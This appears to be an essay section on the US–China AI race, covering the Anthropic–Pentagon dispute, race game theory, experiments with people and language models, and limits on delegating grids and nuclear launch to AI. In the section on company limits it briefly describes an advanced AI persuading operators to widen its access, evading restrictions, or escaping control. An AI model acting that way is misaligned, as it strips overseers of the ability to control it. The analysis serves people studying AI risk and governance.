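People on both sides of the AI race between the United States and China already cite each other. American AI companies invoke the race when they ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reported an academic's warning that China must not lose the race and that falling behind could weaken its position over Taiwan. In September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American models, including Anthropic's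 Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American who wants faster AI development can quote the academic and the minister as evidence that China is racing, even though both were responding to the United States.

Rivals can also misread calls for restraint. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Talking alone can't reassure either side if each feels threatened by the other's speed and suspects that its caution is a trick. But after meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

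The Manhattan Project began partly because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear was reasonable at the time, and Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, still considers the project indispensable because an enemy with the first bomb would have been catastrophic. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work continued. The resulting American monopoly lasted only four years. Governments that hand over control because of a rival may likewise not take it back when they learn that the rival has not done the same.

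### What happened when Anthropic refused

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested a version of C2 for companies. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. The government refused any such restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work.

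Other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its model Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced an agreement on February 27, hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Its contract also allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI says that the military may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction may exclude very little, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a weapon. After public criticism, it added an explicit limit on surveillance of Americans.

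Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2–1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

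Some participants in a student debate at Harvard, described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, argued that a supplier should not have a veto over how the military fights. No maker of rifles or artillery has one, and the United States already has a chain of command under civilian control. That is a fair point about who should decide, but a rifle maker can also decline to sell, as Anthropic did for two uses of its product.

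The Pentagon soon had other suppliers, so the episode supports C2 in cases where one customer can choose among several companies. But the refusal also started a public argument that led to tighter terms on surveillance, and it showed other companies what they might lose by refusing.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic used reasoning like C2 to justify dropping a unilateral commitment. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Anthropic argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In place of the pause commitment, it promised to publish regular risk reports and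 safety goals, and to consider delaying development in some circumstances.

Critics replied that Anthropic was helping to create the race it warned about. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped commitment.

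Anthropic's reason is better than just "someone else will", because Anthropic claims that the world is safer with it at the frontier. That could be true, but a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when competition had made stopping hard. Competitors can reason the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though only after checking that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If every developer keeps such an option, the least careful one can lower the standards of all the others.

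### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppose a rival really will go ahead. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines whether that is an excuse. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone equally able will take the job if he doesn't. If only consequences matter, it is hard to explain why he should refuse.

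Glover thought that the excuse could sometimes work but that people use it far too readily. They overlook side effects, such as the way one person's acceptance encourages others. They also ignore harms too small to notice individually. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm.

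A gradual handover of infrastructure resembles the beans example. Each utility that lets AI run its substations may add too little to a country's dependence for anyone to notice, but after a thousand utilities have done it, the country may be unable to switch the AI off.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams argued against judging actions by their consequences alone. In one of his examples, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job working on them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic colleague will take it and probably push the research further. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores people's special responsibility for what they themselves do, and asks George to set aside the convictions that make him who he is. A general who agreed with Williams could refuse to hand missiles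 to a machine even if a successor was certain to do it. Someone who cared mainly about the potential victims might reply that the general's refusal does nothing to protect them.

Derek Parfit offered an answer that depends less on personal integrity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim, so each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Two countries that both hand over control could be like the two shooters. Parfit's principle explains why both acted wrongly, but it gives less guidance to a country that cannot influence the other.

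### The arms dealer who may be replaced

"Someone else will" often means only that someone else probably will, and the difference can be large. Suppose a militia wants to buy 1,000 rifles and will kill 50 people with them. A dealer considers refusing the order, but another might fill it.

| Chance that another dealer fills the order | Average deaths if the first dealer refuses | Lives saved by refusing, on average |
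|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |

If the chance of being replaced by another seller is 90%, the dealer is right that refusing will probably change nothing. But refusing still saves five lives on average, which is a strong reason to give up the profit on some rifles. Even a dealer who is certain to be replaced might save lives by delaying the militia or making it pay more for fewer rifles.

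The other dealer could also do more harm. If that dealer would certainly sell the militia 1,500 rifles, and deaths rise in proportion, selling 1,000 instead saves 25 lives, because 50 people die rather than 75. Anthropic argues similarly that careful developers should stay at the frontier. This argument can be correct, but every dealer has an incentive to believe that the others are worse.

### When a second handover adds to the danger

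The arms dealer's excuse that someone else would make the sale anyway works only because there is one order to fill. If he arms one militia while another dealer arms its enemy, his sale adds a second armed militia. Countries deciding whether to hand over control are usually in a similar position. If China and the United States each put a superintelligence in charge of their missiles, there would be two such systems, and either could go wrong.

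Suppose that a rival is certain to hand over control and that its handover has a 30% chance of ending human control everywhere. What a second country adds by doing the same depends on how the two handovers are related:

| Situation | Risk if the second country holds back | Risk if it hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| Only one handover can happen, and both would be equally risky | 30% | 30% |
| Only one can happen, and the second country's would be safer | 30% | 20% |
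| Both happen, and some of the same flaws could cause either to fail | 30% | 40% |
| Both happen, and they fail independently | 30% | 51% |

"It makes no difference" is true only in the first row. The second row supports going ahead only if the country can hand over control first and then stop its rival from doing the same. That requires something like a decisive strategic advantage. Drexel thinks neither side is likely to get one, because Chinese developers trail American ones by only months.

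The third row has the same risks as the earlier two-country example, in which a country that also handed over control cut its expected losses from falling behind by 28 and raised its expected losses from the end of human control by only 10. But the rival and every other country also bear that extra risk. If each of them would lose the same 100 from the end of human control, the added expected loss to the two competitors and a single bystander is 30, more than the 28 the country saves. C2 can therefore give a country a selfish reason to hand over control even though doing so harms others.

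Supporters of a second handover can reply that a country's own superintelligence might protect it against the rival's. If the second system could detect and contain failures in the first, two handovers might be safer than one. This argument holds only if the country has good reason to trust its own system more than its rival's and cannot get the same protection from a system that still needs human approval to act.

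A country that is certain its rival will go ahead could also try to make the rival's system safer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing AI alignment methods for the same reason, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. If such help cut the risk posed by the rival's handover from 30% to 20%, everyone would be safer, without the country that helped handing over control of its own infrastructure.

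## Game models of the race

Premise C3 is that falling behind a rival is worse than the risk of handing over control oneself. Whether this is true depends on what each side could gain or lose and what it expects the other to do. Game theorists have modeled such choices. Most of their models are about building a superintelligence, but the same calculations apply to putting one in charge of infrastructure.

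### One country's choice

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US government accepts a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence to avoid a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Because the US government cares only about national survival, it considers a Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate everyone else.

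The physicist Arthur Compton would have objected to treating those outcomes as equal. When physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, Compton thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck, who reported the remark in 1959, wrote that Compton would have stopped if the chance had exceeded about three in a million. The government in the example accepts a risk more than 30,000 times as high.

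To see how Compton's view changes the calculation, suppose that Chinese domination has a harm of 1, extinction has a harm of *k*, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm of going ahead is 0.1*k*. The expected harm of holding back is 0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9), or 0.02*k* + 0.18. The two are equal when *k* is 2.25, so anyone who thinks extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination should hold back. If extinction is ten times as bad, the expected harm is 1 for going ahead and 0.38 for holding back.

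Fear of extinction isn't always a reason to hold back, though. If China had a 60% chance of losing control of its system, holding back would leave a 12% risk of extinction, compared with 10% from going ahead. Someone like Compton would then want the United States to go first, provided that this stopped China from building its system. If China was just as likely to build it afterwards, going first would bring the total risk to almost 21%, and Compton would again want the United States to hold back.

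### Why racers cut corners

The 10% in that example is fixed, but a country or company can make its system safer by working more slowly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety each team would give up to win. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

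Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as the government does in Katzke and Futerman's example. Compton's enmity even towards the Nazis would have been well below 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. If the maximum capability is 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

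| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has, but the chance of disaster if it wins rises by one percentage point. With two teams, it wins half the time, so the cut isn't worth making. With five teams, it wins only a fifth of the time, so it bears the extra danger less often and keeps cutting until its safety level reaches 0.4.

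Knowing more about their own or their rivals' capabilities gives teams more reasons to cut safety. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a strong team that learns a rival is close behind does so to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

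Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model, which is a reason for rivals to build trust or merge their projects. But every team has to race, and each chooses its safety level only once, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to stay out of the race.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though they would both be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back unless the other goes ahead. C3 is true in both games once a rival has gone ahead. If the rival holds back, a country still wants to go ahead in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the trust dilemma.

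Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because winning it is so dangerous. Even a country that escaped attack and kept control of its system might face a coup by the few people who commanded that system. A country that believed this would not want to race if its rivals held back.

They illustrate the game with a table of paired payoffs: 10,10 if both cooperate, 1,1 if both defect, and 2,0 or 0,2 if only one does. Readers normally take the first number in each pair as the payoff of the player who chooses the row. On that reading, cooperating would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. The table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first. One country's payoffs are then:

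| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is worth 10*p* on average, and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Cooperating is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9. A country should therefore cooperate if it sees at least a 12% chance that its rival will, even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

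The threshold is that low because mutual restraint is worth 10 in the model, an illustrative number. If it were worth 3, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

The earlier invented example of two countries, in which losing control was a loss of 100 and falling behind a loss of 40, is also a trust dilemma. If the rival holds back, a country loses nothing by holding back too and an average of 30 by handing over control. If the rival hands over control, the country loses an average of 58 by holding back and 40 by handing over control. Holding back is therefore the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to hold back.

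That example included no prize for being ahead. Suppose being ahead is worth 50, but the country has only a 70% chance of keeping control of the system and collecting the prize. If it hands over control while its rival holds back, its expected gain is 35 and its expected loss is 30, so it does better than by holding back too. Any prize above about 43 turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about C1, the advantage of going first, may therefore also disagree about which game they are in.

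### When both sides would choose a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated when two self-interested states would each stop racing. One of the co-authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses to work on safety may still win later, and its system is then perfectly safe. What the states do depends on four quantities:

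- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Both states pay it, whichever one loses control.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, covers doubts about what building a superintelligence would take. More uncertainty gives the weaker state a better chance.

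Take two equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The safety level of a racing state, *s*, is 0.85, and the boost from racing, *B*, is (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ* = 1.5. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both do the same, here 0.5. The paper's appendix then gives two thresholds for the cost:

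- If the rival pauses, a state pauses too when *C* is at least *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^−*B*) × *q* − 1, which is 1.59.
- If the rival races, a state pauses anyway when *C* is at least *sW* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1, which is 8.86.

These thresholds separate three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. The fourth requires a gap between the states, which the table sets at 0.2. With that gap, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

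| World | Stable outcome | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, cost below 1.59 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Equal states, cost from 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, cost above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Gap of 0.2, cost from 1.35 to 3.56 |

At a cost of 3, equal states could settle on a mutual pause if they trusted each other. With the gap of 0.2, trust wouldn't help, because the frontrunner is likely to win even if it pauses and so prefers to be safe, while the laggard sees cutting corners as its best chance of winning. American companies may be in the frontrunner's position, but nobody knows how to convert a lead of a few months over Chinese companies into a number on this scale.

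Pausing becomes easier if winning is worth less or harder to predict. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the thresholds for equal states to 0.81 and 5.9. Raising *σ* to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.76 and 2.2. Talk of victory as certain and all-or-nothing therefore makes a moratorium harder to reach, even if neither side's technology changes.

With *W* = 1, victory scores 1, subjugation 0 and loss of control −*C*. A *C* of 1.59 is modest for an outcome that might mean extinction, and a leader who agreed with Compton would put *C* far above 8.86 and would pause alone. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the harm from loss of control as high, and cite open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. These are evidence of concern, but a government gives up very little by setting up an institute compared with abandoning a race it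 thinks it can win. Roussel and colleagues also assume the 15% risk, which they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

David Tan, a finance researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a paper about what he calls the "suicide region". In the May 2026 version, titled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost and wins the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the catastrophe if it is unsafe.

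Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 8 and the prize is worth 20. The average results are:

| Cost of the catastrophe to each player | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 8 |

Deploying has a large expected loss in both rows, but letting the rival deploy is worse by 8 in each, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both columns and cancels out of the comparison. The suicide region is the range of prizes for which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. That range runs from 10 to 35 when the loss from catastrophe is 100, and from 10 to 260 when it is 1,000, so players make losing bets over a wider range of prizes when the catastrophe is worse.

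Players who trust their own system more than their rival's have a further reason to deploy first. If each thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the other's only 70%, the advantage of deploying rises from 8 to 18 in the first row and from 8 to 108 in the second. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

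Tan disagrees with Roussel's group because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so waiting does not prevent the catastrophe. In the Roussel group's model, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning with a safe system. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than the better chance of winning that racing offers.

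In Tan's example, a large enough catastrophe would deter deployment if holding back made catastrophe even slightly less likely. Suppose holding back lowered the chance from 20% to 19%. With a catastrophe of 1,000, letting the rival deploy would give an expected loss of 190, slightly less than the 192 from deploying first. With a catastrophe of 100, deploying first would still be better.

Tan's assumption is a strong form of C2, the premise that rivals will go ahead whatever we do. He defends it by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. The assumption could be accurate in the last weeks of a close race, but it is less plausible years earlier, when one side's pause might persuade the other to pause or give both time to make their systems safer.

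Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also assume that a catastrophe would hit both competitors, but in their model the more advanced firm can lower the risk by slowing down. Two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A catastrophe becomes possible when the leader gets ahead of that research, and it ends both firms' profits.

Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about half and cuts its rival's by nearly a fifth. Suppose also that the yearly chance of disaster is constant once a firm is ahead of safety research. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms can't sustain restraint if that chance is below about 10%. Between 10% and 18%, they might both race or both keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above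 18%, racing without pause is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

So shared risk can restrain selfish firms, but in this example only when it is very high, because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would slow down at a lower level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes racing more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns about a rival may be tempted to race but can't respond to the rival's choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and the fear of starting a race discourages cheating. A firm that could hide its progress for six months while racing at twice the safe pace could gain a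 lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if such delays are short.

### How people and language models play

All these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race game online in pairs to see what people actually do. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

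A winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. The chance depended on how often they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Suppose both players had to make the same choice throughout a race of average length, nine rounds. Their average points would be:

| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

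In this simplified version, both risk levels produce a trust dilemma. At 60% risk, playing Safe is better only for someone who is at least 68% sure that the opponent will do the same, while at 90% risk, being 3% sure is enough. Yet people chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. Their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, which gave the paper its title, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, so both findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

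If the finding about opponents holds up, it supports the idea that rivals' restraint is conditional, which counts against the strong form of C2. It also suggests that raising the danger might slow a race less than Roussel and colleagues expect, since people may pay more attention to their rivals than to the risk.

Companies may increasingly ask AI for advice on such decisions. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues compared the people from that experiment with seven language models playing the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%.

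The people also varied more in how they played than the models did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, they found 11 common patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. If many companies took advice from the same model, they might all race or all hold back, whereas human managers would probably differ.

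Pham and colleagues sometimes added a description of the company's executive to the model's instructions, on a scale from very cautious to very daring. Changing the description from very cautious to very daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An executive who wanted a reason to race could therefore get one from the model by writing a suitable prompt.

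The models may not have fully understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. All of these models are weaker than the best of December 2026, so newer models might play quite differently. Neither experiment tested shared catastrophe, because a player who took risks could lose only their own points.

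### Who pays when a system fails

Infrastructure run by a superintelligence risks both losses that fall mostly on the company using it and losses that everyone shares. If the system causes a blackout, the grid company that relied on it suffers early and heavily. It loses revenue, repairs equipment and may have to pay compensation, while its competitors keep running. If the system escapes human control, the company that let it out may suffer no more than anyone else.

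Suppose the imaginary grid company would gain $10 million a year by dropping human approval, but doing so would create a 1% chance each year of a blackout that costs the company $2 billion. That is an expected loss of $20 million a year. The company should keep approval even if the operator across the border has dropped it, because the rival's decision doesn't reduce this loss. C3 is therefore false in this case, even if the two operators don't trust each other and have no agreement.

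Now suppose that dropping approval also creates a one in 10,000 chance each year that the system escapes human control. The company can lose at most everything it owns, say $20 billion, so the risk costs it at most $2 million a year on average. If permanent loss of control would do $1,000 trillion of harm to the world, the average cost to everyone is $100 billion a year, and the company would ignore nearly all of that cost. If its rivals were already running similar systems, it could also reason, as Tan's players do, that the catastrophe might happen anyway.

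A government can make developers bear more of the harm their systems might cause. Tan suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. A developer would behave as if it cared about both players only if the penalty for an unsafe system were twice the harm to each of them. Nobody could deposit enough to cover human extinction, so Tan thinks the method works best for severe but survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could still choose to forfeit its deposit if the prize for winning the race were large enough.

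How the harm from a failure is split between the operator and others differs by sector. A trading firm whose system malfunctions can go bankrupt in an hour, as Knight Capital nearly did, but it may also damage the markets that other firms depend on. An army whose guns shoot down its own aircraft has a strong reason to fix them whatever its enemies do. If it gives a system control of its nuclear weapons and the system starts a war by mistake, its enemies and many other countries suffer too. Whether the army holds back may then depend on whether it thinks its enemies would do the same.

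The grid company's fear of ordinary blackouts also protects the world from an escaped superintelligence. If the company dropped approval, it would gain $10 million a year, but blackouts and escapes would cost it an average of $22 million a year. A better system might cut the chance of a blackout by 90% without making an escape less likely. The company's average cost would then fall to $4 million, and it would drop approval. Escapes would still cost everyone else an average of $100 billion a year.

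## Limits on delegation that rivals could accept

Both the grid company's board and governments have options between approving every order and handing over full control. A limit is more likely to last if others can check that a party is keeping it, and if that party can keep it without losing much when its rivals don't.

| Limit | What it restricts | Who could check | What it costs a party that complies alone |
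|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits inside a company | What one system can reach and do | Auditors, insurers, regulators | Some of the savings that rivals enjoy |
| Rules for an industry | How firms under one government use AI | Regulators who can inspect and fine | Business lost to firms elsewhere |
| Nuclear launch pledge | The final decision to launch | Almost nobody outside the chain of command | Little, unless its leaders might die before deciding |
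| Threat of sabotage | A rival's bid for dominance | Spies, and inspectors if both sides agree | Its lead, if the threat does not stop the rival |
| Moratorium | Building superintelligence | Inspectors who track chips and data centres | Its lead, and the benefits of better AI |

### Limits inside a company

Stix and colleagues propose limits based on a system's deployment context (the job it does and where), its affordances (the things it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do with them). A company can set these limits without knowing how capable or well aligned its system is. They take this approach because researchers do not agree on which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be.

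The grid company would first assess the deployment context. Mistakes by a system that transcribes old maintenance records do much less harm than mistakes by one that controls switching. Switching is high-stakes because errors can be severe and a complex grid leaves little time to stop them from spreading. Staff would then attack the system in tests and trace how a failure could spread to other systems, including those of neighbouring grids. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, at this stage whatever the benefits and safeguards.

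Next, the company lists everything the system can reach. For each item it asks whether the job requires it and what else it would make possible:

| Affordance | Does switching require it? | What else it makes possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live meter readings | Yes | Little, if data flows only one way | Keep |
| Breaker controls | Yes, if the system acts by itself | Blacking out a hospital | Keep, with narrow permissions |
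| Creating user accounts | No | Giving itself more access | Remove |
| The open internet | No | Copying itself elsewhere | Remove |
| Messages to a neighbour's AI | Sometimes | Joint mistakes, or cooperation against both owners | Allow only fixed types of message |

The company can also use permissions to limit which orders the system issues without approval. Suppose that 170 of the 180 orders an hour involve breakers that can interrupt only a few streets, while the other ten affect hospitals or lines to neighbouring grids. The company could let the system issue the 170 alone and require approval for the ten. Ten reviews at six minutes each take an hour of dispatchers' time, and two dispatchers have an hour and a half available between them. Engineers decide in advance which breakers need approval, so the dispatchers don't have to rely on the system to tell them which orders are risky. But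 170 small orders could add up to a dangerous change, so the company would also need an automatic limit on their combined effect.

Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced system might persuade people to give it more access. After a blackout, the switching system could report that control of 20 more breakers would have prevented it, and the claim might be true. The company could require a month's delay before any expansion of the system's access and leave the decision to people who do not work with the system.

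An auditor could check most of this by comparing the written limits with the system's actual accounts and connections. Complying when rivals don't also costs a company fairly little, because it keeps the savings from the 170 routine orders. Stix and colleagues expect the method to become less effective as systems improve, partly because restrictions make a system less useful and partly because a very advanced system might get around them in unforeseen ways. The method therefore offers more protection against the AI of 2026 than against a superintelligence.

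### Rules for an industry

If every competitor has to keep the same limits, none loses business by keeping them. But in early 2026 most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues noted, though a few governments were beginning to write them into law.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must design such systems so that people can override and stop them. Companies that use them must keep their logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee them. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so a grid company could let its system act alone as long as staff could intervene.

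The switching system may not count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to fit. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A company could argue that software for cutting costs doesn't qualify.

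These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and member governments backed moving the date to December 2, 2027. Suppliers of infrastructure AI can assess their own compliance, but national authorities can demand their records. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not apply to military systems.

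The United States relies more on voluntary advice. In December 2025 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and several foreign partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that run physical equipment. The document advises operators to send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network, to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and to plan for the AI's failure. It also warns against letting language models make safety decisions. Binding reliability standards do require American grid operators to staff their control rooms with certified people, which preserves some of the skill needed to take over from a machine.

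Limits on delegation are easier to impose on power grids than on finance, because a trading firm can shift its business to a country that lets software do more. A regional grid cannot move abroad, although its industrial customers can.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to human control of nuclear launches. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* argued in July 2024 that this made a joint pledge unattractive to China, because China would seem to be giving in to a commitment the US had already made. But four months later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

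Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes their statement as a sign of growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Each side gives up little by making the pledge, since leaders do not want to be replaced and a person can decide quickly. A state that feared a surprise attack on its leaders would give up more, because it could not rely on automatic retaliation.

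The pledge covers only the decision. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes that decision from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Yuan (2026), in a brief on Chinese views of military AI, describes generative AI as a way to produce information that supports decisions and to help commanders follow a changing battlefield. A president could therefore keep the pledge while reading a warning written by AI, choosing from three strikes that AI had proposed, and never seeing the option of waiting for better evidence.

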